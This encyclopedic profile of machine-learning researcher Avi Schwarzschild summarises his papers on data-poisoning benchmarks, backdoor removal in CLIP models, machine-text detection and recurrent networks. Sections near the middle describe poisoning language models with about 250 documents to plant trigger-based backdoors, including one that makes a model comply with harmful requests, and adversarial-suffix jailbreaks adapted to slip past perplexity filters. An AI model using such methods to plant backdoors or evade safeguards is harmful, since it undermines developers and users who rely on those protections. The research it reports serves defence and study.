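# Avi Schwarzschild: research career from the University of Maryland to Carnegie Mellon

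## Education, positions and collaborators

Avi Schwarzschild is a machine learning researcher who studies the security of neural networks and their ability to solve problems harder than those they were trained on. He received his doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2023 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. His main work, all of it done with collaborators, consists of a benchmark of data-poisoning attacks, in which an attacker tampers with some of a model's training data; a series of recurrent networks that solve harder problems by running longer; TOFU, a test of whether language models can unlearn chosen facts; and a definition of memorization based on compression.

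### Degrees and posts

Schwarzschild's three degrees are all in applied mathematics. According to his CV, he received a bachelor's degree from Columbia University in May 2017, a master's from the University of Washington in June 2018, and a PhD in applied mathematics and scientific computation from the University of Maryland in May 2023. His PhD thesis is titled *Deep Thinking Systems: Logical Extrapolation with Recurrent Neural Networks*, according to his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

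In June 2022, while still a doctoral student, he joined Arthur, a machine learning company in New York City, as a research fellow. The fellowship ended in February 2023 according to his CV, or in March according to his homepage. He began his postdoctoral position at Carnegie Mellon in August 2023.

Schwarzschild's homepage and CV name Tom Goldstein as his doctoral adviser and Zico Kolter as his postdoctoral adviser. Zachary Lipton co-wrote two of Schwarzschild's best-known Carnegie Mellon papers with him and Kolter, but neither source lists Lipton as an adviser. Kolter heads the university's Machine Learning Department. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*, he also sits on OpenAI's board, chairs its safety and security committee, and co-founded the security company Gray Swan AI.

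Schwarzschild seems to have left Carnegie Mellon in 2025. His 2024 CV lists the postdoctoral post as ongoing, but *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, November 2025) lists him, seventh of ten authors, at the University of North Carolina. This is the latest dated evidence of his affiliation, and it gives no campus, department or job title, so his present position is unclear.

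### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. A large network has billions of parameters.

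Training sets the network's parameters. A program runs examples through the network and measures the error of the outputs with a formula called the loss. It then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, shifts the parameter slightly that way, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Researchers test the result on examples they held back, because a low loss on the training examples can mean overfitting, where the network has fitted the particulars of those examples and does worse on new ones.

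A large language model (LLM) is a neural network for text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The model uses these embeddings to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

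Developers usually train such models in stages. The first and by far the largest stage uses raw text from the web. Meta trained its LLaMA-2 models, released in 2023, on two trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues from the resulting parameters on a smaller dataset, often pairs of instructions and good responses, so that the model answers a request when it might otherwise just continue the text. One instruction dataset that Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used in *NEFTune* has only 25,000 questions.

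### Maryland and Arthur

Goldstein co-authored every paper that dblp lists for Schwarzschild from 2019 to 2022, and Micah Goldblum co-authored all but one. The three first published together in 2019, on an experimental study of deep learning theory. Schwarzschild and Goldblum shared the lead on the poisoning benchmark and on a paper about attacks on high-frequency trading systems, according to the equal-contribution marks on Schwarzschild's homepage. His work on recurrent networks had other co-authors, including Arjun Gupta, Eitan Borgnia and Arpit Bansal. Bansal and Schwarzschild are joint first authors of the 2022 paper from that work.

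John Dickerson co-authored the poisoning benchmark in 2020, during Schwarzschild's university work, and was at the company Arthur when Schwarzschild wrote a paper there on explanations of neural networks. That paper, from March 2023, is the first in dblp's list without Goldstein's name.

Its subject is post hoc explainers, tools that score how much each input influenced a trained network's prediction. For a network that sorts houses by price, the inputs might include a building's age and location. Popular explainers such as LIME and SHAP often rank the same inputs differently for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the people they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work.

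In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues changed how the network is trained and left the explainers unchanged. They added a second term to the usual loss to penalize disagreement between two explainers. This term combines the correlation between the explainers' raw scores with the correlation between their ranks, because two sets of scores can match well on one measure and poorly on the other. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the term counts relative to the usual loss.

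Training requires explainers whose scores change smoothly with the network's parameters, which ruled out some popular ones. The team chose two that use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input. Grad takes the gradient at the input, and IntGrad averages it along a path to that input.

With the two terms weighted equally, agreement rose on data outside the training set. On a dataset of Californian housing, Grad and IntGrad agreed on which of two inputs mattered more for 87% of pairs before the new training and 96% after it. Agreement between LIME and another explainer, SmoothGrad, rose from 56% to 79%, though the loss used neither. Greater agreement reduced accuracy, by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity. On all three datasets in the study, the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model, which the team took as the minimum for a useful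 result.

Two explainers can agree and both be wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus alone does not make a network easier to interpret, but they recommend it as a sanity check because it matters less which explainer a data scientist picks if they all agree. They also suspect that the new term makes a network behave more like a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, so Grad and IntGrad would then agree. If so, some of the agreement comes from making the network simpler. Schwarzschild is the first of the five authors, with a note that he did the work at Arthur, and the paper appeared at AIES 2023, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

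*NEFTune* followed in October 2023 and came from the Maryland group. Schwarzschild had started at Carnegie Mellon two months earlier, but the paper lists his affiliation as Maryland. He is ninth of thirteen authors, and only the first three (Neel Jain, Ping-yeh Chiang and Yuxin Wen) have asterisks by their names.

The method is a small change to fine-tuning. At each training step, a program draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every entry in the text's embeddings, multiplies these numbers by α/√(Ld) and adds the results to the embeddings. L is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in each embedding, and α is a noise strength that the developer chooses. Dividing by √(Ld) keeps the overall size of the noise near α/√3 regardless of the text's length. The rest of the training is unchanged, and the noise adds almost no computation.

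Jain and colleagues measured the effect with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. The score is the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction set, it rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. This was the largest gain among four instruction sets, over which the average score rose from 57.71% to 72.80%. With QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory, the gain on Alpaca was under five points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

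The team attributes the gains to less overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on Alpaca but a slightly lower one on a different instruction set, and its answers to the training prompts copied less of the dataset's wording. It also wrote longer answers, which both people and automatic judges tend to prefer. The team argues that length alone cannot account for the gains, but a score that depends on a judge's preferences is weaker evidence than one that depends on correct answers. Other groups also used the technique. In *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), a study of language models for clinical use, researchers tried it in place of their standard instruction fine-tuning and got their best results with α at 5.

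### Carnegie Mellon and after

Schwarzschild gained a second group of co-authors when he moved to Kolter's group. Pratyush Maini, Zhili Feng, Lipton and Kolter wrote both TOFU and the paper on compression with him in 2024. His homepage lists Maini, Feng and Schwarzschild as equal contributors to TOFU, and Schwarzschild and Feng as equal contributors to the compression paper. Alexander Robey began writing with him in 2025. dblp lists four papers they co-wrote that year, including one on the weaknesses of unlearning tests and one on adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker appends to a prompt to get past a model's safeguards.

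Schwarzschild kept working with Maryland researchers after moving to Carnegie Mellon. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector of machine-written text. Five of the paper's eight authors were at Maryland, and Schwarzschild was the only one at Carnegie Mellon. He is listed second, with a note that he and Abhimanyu Hans contributed equally.

Detectors of this kind often start from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Its logarithm is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each token in the text. Machine-written text tends to score low because language models generate tokens that language models rate as probable, while people make less predictable choices.

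An unusual prompt can cause a simple detector to class machine-written text as human. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the request, but the detector measures the perplexity of the answer alone, which is high because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together.

Binoculars corrects for this with a second quantity, called cross-perplexity. Two closely related language models process the same text, and at each position Binoculars calculates how improbable one model's next-token predictions are according to the other. The result estimates how much perplexity to expect from a machine writing in that context. The detector's score is the logarithm of the perplexity divided by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. An odd subject raises both figures, so the ratio changes much less than perplexity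 alone, while human writing still tends to raise perplexity more than cross-perplexity. The capybara text scored 0.73, and the detector classes anything below 0.901 as machine-written.

The main experiments used two models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Hans and colleagues trained nothing on ChatGPT's writing, yet the detector caught over 90% of the ChatGPT texts in their tests while flagging only 0.01% of human texts. They chose this strict limit because falsely accusing a human author does the most harm. Earlier work they cite found that commercial detectors marked 48–76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

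The score measures how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced a text, so passages that models have memorized are hard to classify, whoever wrote them. The tests behind the 90% figure used older models, including GPT-3.5 (through ChatGPT), LLaMA-2 and Falcon. Theoretical work suggests that detection gets harder as models' writing becomes more like human writing, so the figure may not hold for models of 2026. The paper appeared at ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

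In 2025 Schwarzschild also began publishing with Dimitris Papailiopoulos's group. Nayoung Lee and Ziyang Cai co-authored both papers that dblp lists from this collaboration. The papers concern length generalization, the ability of a model trained on short problems to solve longer ones. This topic is close to the question of his thesis, as is the November 2025 retrofitting paper, on which he again worked with Goldstein and Goldblum.

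## Comparing data-poisoning attacks under equal conditions

Data poisoning is tampering with some of a model's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. Developers often collect more training data from the web than anyone can check by hand, which gives attackers an opening. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) cite a survey of 28 organizations that feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning, and test how far the published attacks justify that fear.

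### One chosen image or a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label a particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. The attacker slightly alters some photographs of frogs and leaves them where the developer will collect them for training. The altered photographs still look like frogs and carry the right label, but the network represents them internally in nearly the same way as the airplane. If the attack works, a network trained on them labels the airplane photograph "frog". Researchers call this a triggerless attack because the attacker never has to alter the airplane photograph.

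A backdoor attack also requires the attacker to change the input once the model is in use, by adding a chosen pattern called the trigger. The model then gives the wrong answer on any image that contains the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from 2017 in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

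### Retesting the attacks

By 2020 several teams had reported high success rates for data-poisoning attacks, but each had chosen its own network, training method and number of poisoned images. The inventors of the convex polytope attack limited how far any pixel could change, but compared their attack with feature collision, an older one that had no such limit. They also tested only one pair of classes, ships and frogs, with 50 trials per experiment. Another team chose its pairs at random but ran only ten trials on a standard set of images.

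Schwarzschild and colleagues retested four attacks. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, are triggerless. The other two, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor, install a trigger using correctly labeled images. The team first recreated an original setup for each attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They ran 100 trials with randomly chosen images, then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash where the original setup already met the condition.

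| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Common training practices | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| A widely used network (ResNet-18) | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Smaller changes to the images | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Separate data for pre-training and fine-tuning | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| A network the attacker has not seen | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |

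The common training practices had the broadest effect, lowering every attack's success rate by at least 41 percentage points. They include data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images, and SGD, the usual training algorithm for image networks. The team also concluded that SGD by itself makes networks much harder to poison, but the evidence is mixed. With augmentation on, switching from another algorithm, Adam, to SGD cut convex polytope's success rate from 37% to 12% (the 12% is from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 19.09%). Feature collision's rate rose from 42% to 51%, though that increase could be chance.

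Triggerless attacks also depended on the exact target photograph. When the team flipped it left to right, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. An attacker who wants a real car to escape detection cannot know exactly how it will appear on camera, so these attacks look less dangerous in the physical world than their original results suggested. Some poisoned images that were meant to look natural were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognizable.

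### The benchmark

The benchmark applies the same rules to every attack. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and backdoor attacks may use a trigger of five by five pixels. There are two training settings:

- In transfer learning, the developer takes a network already trained on other data, freezes most of it and trains only the final layer on new data. The network's earlier training uses a related dataset, CIFAR-100. The new data consists of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisoned.
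- In training from scratch, the network starts from random parameters and learns from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 500 are poisoned.

A second dataset, TinyImageNet, has more classes and allows 250 poisoned images in either setting. The team also added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. Goldstein had co-written the papers introducing three of the six attacks in the benchmark: feature collision, convex polytope and Witches' Brew.

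| Attack | Transfer, known network (%) | Transfer, unseen networks (%) | From scratch, CIFAR-10 (%) | From scratch, TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | 32 |

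On CIFAR-10, shown in the first three columns of results, the four older attacks did not exceed 33%, though they had succeeded 69–92% of the time in their original setups. Witches' Brew clearly led when networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but Bullseye Polytope scored higher on TinyImageNet, 44% to 32%. The TinyImageNet comparison used only 25 trials per attack, too few to show a reliable difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the published methods posed no practical threat, but that some recent ones gave cause for concern.

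They also found that the usual measure of an attacker's budget, the percentage of the data poisoned, was misleading. When they held it at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%. Which of two attacks appears stronger can therefore depend on the size of the training set, even if both poison 1% of the images.

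The team searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class to judge how many images an attacker could realistically plant. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, so they considered 25 poisoned images in a class of 250 a large budget.

### The dataset-security survey

The benchmark covers only attacks that try to make an image classifier assign a particular wrong label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, on which Schwarzschild is fifth of nine authors, covers much more of the field. It appeared as a preprint six months after the benchmark and in an IEEE journal in 2023.

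Goldblum and colleagues divide attacks into those that change only the training data and backdoor attacks, which also need a trigger after training. They sort the first group by technique, and distinguish attacks on particular inputs from attacks that damage a model's overall performance. In one older example, an attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate email, and a filter trained on them starts to block legitimate messages. Goldblum and colleagues also separate backdoor attacks that work on many kinds of network from those tailored to one.

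They classify defenses by the stage at which a developer can act. A developer can look for poisoned examples in the data, test whether a finished model contains a backdoor, repair the model, or use a training method that resists poisoning. One test of a finished model reconstructs the trigger. For each label, a program computes the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor.

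The survey lists fair comparison as one of the field's open problems. It cites the benchmark as a start but notes that the benchmark still lacked many methods.

### Removing backdoors from vision-language models

Schwarzschild returned to backdoors after his move to Carnegie Mellon, this time to test a repair method. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. Schwarzschild is third of nine authors, and the journal version appeared in 2025.

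CLIP's basic training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A stronger form of training also brings together the embeddings of an image and an altered copy of it, and does the same for text. The repair method, from *CleanCLIP*, fine-tunes a poisoned model on a small clean dataset with both kinds of loss. That paper had shown that the method worked on models given only the basic training.

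Verma and colleagues trained models on six million image-caption pairs. In 3,000 of them, or 0.05%, the image contained a trigger and the caption named a banana. The models then labeled more than 99% of images containing the trigger as bananas. The team applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs and counted a repair as successful if the trigger worked at most 5% of the time and accuracy did not fall significantly.

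After basic training, the repair left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged (23.8% before, 24.0% after). After the stronger training, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 13.1%, a relative drop of 45%. The team also poisoned an existing, more accurate CLIP model by fine-tuning it. Repairing that model caused relative accuracy drops of 17% with the basic loss and 33% with the stronger one, so using the basic loss did not guarantee that the repair would preserve accuracy. The difference between basic and stronger training may be because CleanCLIP uses the same two losses as the stronger training and so adds little that is new.

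These backdoors succeeded far more often than those in the 2020 benchmark, but the results do not conflict, because the attacker here could attach a false caption to an image, while the benchmark required correct labels. Both papers indicate that the success rate of an attack or defense in one training setup may not hold in another.

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) later proposed a different way to clean CLIP models by fine-tuning. In the 2024 preprint, they argue that CleanCLIP has another weakness: it works reasonably well against some attacks but fails against structured triggers, and a defender does not know in advance which trigger an attacker has used.

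Repair can still work well in narrower settings. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a likely trigger from a CLIP model that a supplier has adapted to a particular task, then briefly fine-tunes the model on images containing that trigger. Against one attack, BadCLIP, this cut the success rate from 98.48% to 7.61%, while accuracy fell only from 81.76% to 81.35%. The defender needs full access to the model and some clean, labeled images for the task.

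### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied how many poisoned samples an attack on a language model needs. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned samples planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

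The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents largely determined success, which supports the benchmark's objection to percentages but goes further. No such rule held across attacks in the benchmark paper, where convex polytope did worse with 500 poisoned images among 50,000 than with 5 among 500. The experiments differed in design as well as in type of model. The 2020 team compared rival attacks that had to make small changes to correctly labeled images, while the 2025 team studied one attack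 at a time and let the attacker write whole documents. The low success rates in the benchmark are therefore no reason to think that language models are safe from poisoning.

The 2025 study also does not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and the team did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. The team studied only simple behaviors, and more complex ones might need more poisoned documents.

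### Simple defenses for language models

In September 2023 the Maryland group tested defenses against attacks that manipulate the prompt instead of the training data (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*). They used an attack from earlier that year, in which a program searches for an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a harmful request that makes the model answer it. They adapted four standard defenses from research on image classifiers and tried them on small open models, most with seven billion parameters.

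The first defense was a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, since the attack strings look like gibberish. A version that checked short stretches of text caught every attack on the five models tested, but it also rejected about 9% of ordinary prompts. The team then adapted the attack to keep perplexity low. The most effective version of this attack succeeded 52% of the time without the filter, but only 32% of its prompts got past the filter. Jain and colleagues considered the filter too imprecise to use alone and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defenses.

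Paraphrasing was also effective. When ChatGPT reworded each prompt first, the attack's success rate against the Vicuna model fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack string. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10–15%. The team showed that an attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can make it reproduce the attack string, although this would be harder if the model were secret.

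The third defense, retokenization, splits the prompt into smaller tokens than usual. It reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna only to 52% and did not protect another model, Falcon. It also made Vicuna somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests that contained no attack string.

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them, failed. Finding a single attack string could take hours, so the team used harmful prompts written by people instead. The attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

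Jain and colleagues presented the work as a starting point and did not claim to have shown that language models can be secured. They left open which defenses could run reliably with little downside for ordinary users, and whether attacks adapted to a known defense would also work against a hidden one. Their most important open question was about the programs that search for attack strings. These needed thousands of model evaluations, while an attack on an image classifier might need one. The team warned that if these programs improved significantly, language models could become as hard to defend as image classifiers.

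## Recurrent networks that solve harder problems by running longer

Someone who can solve a small maze can usually solve a large one by working on it for longer. In his thesis, *Deep Thinking Systems* (2023), Schwarzschild asks whether a neural network trained only on easy problems can learn a procedure that also solves harder ones when it runs for longer. He calls this ability logical extrapolation.

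An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own parameters, so it cannot take extra steps on a harder problem. Schwarzschild used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. After training, a user can run the block more times without adding parameters.

### Recurrence compared with depth

In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested whether reusing one block makes a network less accurate than giving every layer its own parameters. They used four image datasets and mazes, and compared networks of equal effective depth, which is the number of layers an input passes through, counting repeats. For example, a network with four ordinary layers and a one-layer block that runs three times has an effective depth of seven.

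Accuracy changed with depth in almost the same way for recurrent and feed-forward networks. On CIFAR-10, a recurrent network with 12 million parameters and an effective depth of 15 nearly matched the accuracy of a 15-layer feed-forward network with 31 million parameters.

Recurrent and feed-forward networks also processed images similarly. The team trained linear classifiers to predict an image's label from each network's intermediate results, called features. The classifiers' test accuracy rose from 82.3% after one run of the recurrent network's block to 90.3% after four, and from 81.6% to 90.6% across the four separate blocks of a feed-forward network.

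The results of this study showed that recurrence can replace depth. The maze networks were tested on mazes of the same size as their training mazes, so the results did not show whether recurrence helps with harder problems.

### From easy problems to harder ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, took up that question. In their networks, one layer converts the problem into features, a four-layer block updates the features repeatedly, and three final layers convert them into an answer. For a problem x and m iterations of the block, the output is

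h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where p is the first layer, r is the block and h is the final layers. Ten iterations give an effective depth of 1 + 40 + 3 = 44.

All the layers are convolutional, so each output value depends on a small neighborhood of the input and the same parameters apply at every position. The network can therefore process a string or maze of any size, but information must pass through many layers to cross a large one.

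The team used three tasks:

- In prefix sums, the input is a string of bits. The output at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and faced 40-bit and 44-bit strings in testing.
- In mazes, the network receives a picture and marks the shortest path. It trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells, and the test set had 10,000 mazes of 13×13. A single wrong pixel made an answer count as wrong.
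- In chess puzzles, the network marks the piece to move and its destination. The puzzles came from the website Lichess, which rates their difficulty from players' attempts. The training set had 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385, and the test set had 100,000 rated above that.

A four-bit example from Schwarzschild's thesis shows how prefix sums work:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
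| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Output bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A short program can compute whether the number of 1s so far is even (0) or odd (1) at each position in a bit string of any length. It starts with 0, reads the bits in order, and flips its current answer whenever it reads a 1. Changing the first bit would flip every output, so even the last output of a long string depends on the first bit.

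At an effective depth of 48, the recurrent networks solved 35% of the 40-bit strings and the feed-forward networks solved 23%. Running the recurrent networks for more iterations raised their accuracy above 90%. The team also tried feed-forward networks with depths of 132, 264 and 528, but the best result was 53%.

Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger test mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations. The gains on chess puzzles were modest. Schwarzschild and colleagues noted that a puzzle's rating may be a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

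The networks' outputs after each iteration gave some evidence that they had learned a procedure. On one 40-bit string, the early bits settled first and the later ones followed in order, much as in the short program. But on one maze, the answer was right for two iterations and then a few pixels became wrong. The reported accuracies partly avoid this problem because the team used the output from the iteration with the highest confidence.

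### Overthinking and two remedies

Overthinking occurs when a recurrent network runs for too many steps and loses a correct answer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues suspected that small distortions build up as the recurrent block processes its own output, until the features no longer describe the original problem. The 2021 networks received the problem only once, at the start.

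Their first remedy, recall, gives the block the original problem at every step. If φₙ stands for the features after n iterations, the update rule changes from φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁) to

φₙ = r([φₙ₋₁, x]),

where the square brackets mean that the features and the problem go in together. An extra layer combines them, so each iteration now has five layers.

The other remedy is a change to training called the progressive loss. A network that always trains with 30 iterations may learn behavior that works only at a particular iteration. To prevent this, the training program picks a random number n and runs the block n times. It treats the result as a new starting point, runs the block another k times, with k also random and n + k at most 30, and measures the error of the answer. The network thus has to learn to improve an answer from an arbitrary intermediate state. The full loss is

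L = (1 − α) · L_max + α · L_prog,

where L_max is the usual loss after all 30 iterations, L_prog is the progressive loss, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The best weights were 1 for prefix sums, 0.01 for mazes and 0.5 for chess.

The table gives the highest average accuracy of each type of network, in percent. The chess networks were trained on the easiest 600,000 puzzles and tested on the next 100,000.

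| Network | Prefix sums, 32 to 512 bits | Mazes, 9×9 to 59×59 | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Recurrent | 0 | 0 | 78.8 |
| With progressive loss only | 11.3 | 0 | 82.3 |
| With recall only | 96.2 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| With both | 97.1 | 97.3 | 82.7 |

Recall was essential on mazes and prefix sums, the two tasks where problems grew in size. Adding the progressive loss to recall raised accuracy on mazes by about 15 points. On prefix sums, it made little difference to accuracy, but the networks reached their best result after 237 iterations instead of 466. On chess, either recall or the progressive loss alone did nearly as well as both, but only networks with both kept their accuracy when they ran for much longer.

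These averages exclude networks that did not reach 99% accuracy on their training data. That rule removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks, so the table covers successful training runs rather than typical ones.

Bansal and colleagues also tried much larger mazes. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze. The paper gives both 10,000 and 20,000 as the number of iterations this took, but the reported depth of 100,004 layers fits 20,000.

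In another experiment, the team ran networks on one maze for 50 iterations and then replaced their features with those from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze at least 97% of the time, while those without recall never did. The project's repository, *deep thinking*, includes code for reproducing such experiments and a reproducibility report by Sean McLeish and Long Tran.

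### Mazes that differ in more than size

A network that has learned to solve mazes in general should handle changes other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this on the best maze network from the 2022 paper in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). They confirmed the original result, as the network solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99×99 when given 3,000 iterations. But it failed on other changes that look minor to a person.

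All the training mazes began at a dead end, a cell with only one way out. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starting points with several exits, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also fell sharply when they added loops, which the training mazes lacked, and running the network beyond 30 iterations did not help.

The network's failures on mazes with loops suggest that it had learned dead-end filling, a simple method that blocks off dead ends one after another until only the path from start to finish remains. This method fails on mazes with loops because a loop has no dead end to fill. Knutson and colleagues ran the method and the network on 143,000 mazes, and the outputs matched 98.8% of the time, including on mazes that both got wrong. The match is imperfect because dead-end filling can handle a starting point with several exits, and the network often could not.

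Training on some mazes with loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the new networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and the team could not identify any method the networks followed. So the original network seems to have learned a procedure that fitted its narrow training set. Its success on huge mazes does not extend to mazes of other kinds.

Knutson and colleagues also corrected part of the explanation for that success. On most mazes, the networks' features kept switching between two states after the networks had solved the maze, instead of settling on a fixed set as Bansal and colleagues had thought. The switching did not affect accuracy, but it matters for anyone who wants to stop the network automatically when its features stop changing.

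### Unstable training

The accuracy of these networks also varied widely between training runs. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 networks with recall on 32-bit prefix sums, using different random starting parameters. Only two solved more than 90% of 512-bit strings. These networks had 32 channels per layer, compared with 400 in the 2022 networks, so the result does not contradict the 97% in the table above. It shows how much the method can depend on a network's size and random starting parameters.

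Bear and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the features. Nothing in the original design stops them from growing at each iteration, and after hundreds of iterations the numbers can become too large for a computer to handle. The team's solution was to constrain the block so that it always brings two sets of features closer together. For any features φ and φ′ and the same problem x,

‖r(φ, x) − r(φ′, x)‖ ≤ K ‖φ − φ′‖, with K less than 1.

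A standard theorem then guarantees that repeated steps lead to a single end point, wherever they start. The team kept K close to 1 because a network that settles too quickly cannot carry information across a large problem.

With this constraint and some smaller changes, 28 of 30 networks scored above 90% on 512-bit strings. Training the new design on 9×9 mazes often produced trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the team trained it on 17×17 mazes instead. On chess, it did about as well as the older design.

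### Recurrence in language models

Schwarzschild later worked on extrapolation in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (NeurIPS 2024) adds each digit's position to the embeddings of numbers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (ICML 2025), the researchers train a model on its own answers to gradually harder problems. According to dblp, Schwarzschild is tenth of eleven authors on the first paper and third of five on the second.

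Huginn, a language model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, builds more directly on his recurrent networks. Goldstein is the last of the paper's nine authors, and Schwarzschild is not among them. Geiping and colleagues cite three of Schwarzschild's papers as evidence that recurrence helps networks learn algorithms, and they take recall from the 2022 paper. They also credit his earlier work for the practice of randomly varying the number of iterations during training.

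Huginn has two layers that process the text, a four-layer block that repeats, and two layers that predict the next token. The block starts from random numbers s₀ and follows the rule sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), where e is the processed text. Giving the block e at every iteration is the same idea as recall. With 32 iterations, about the average in training, the model has an effective depth of 132 layers. It has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 800 billion tokens.

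On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model solved none with one iteration and 35% with 32 iterations, or 42% under more lenient scoring. Easier tasks needed fewer iterations. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, came close to its peak after eight.

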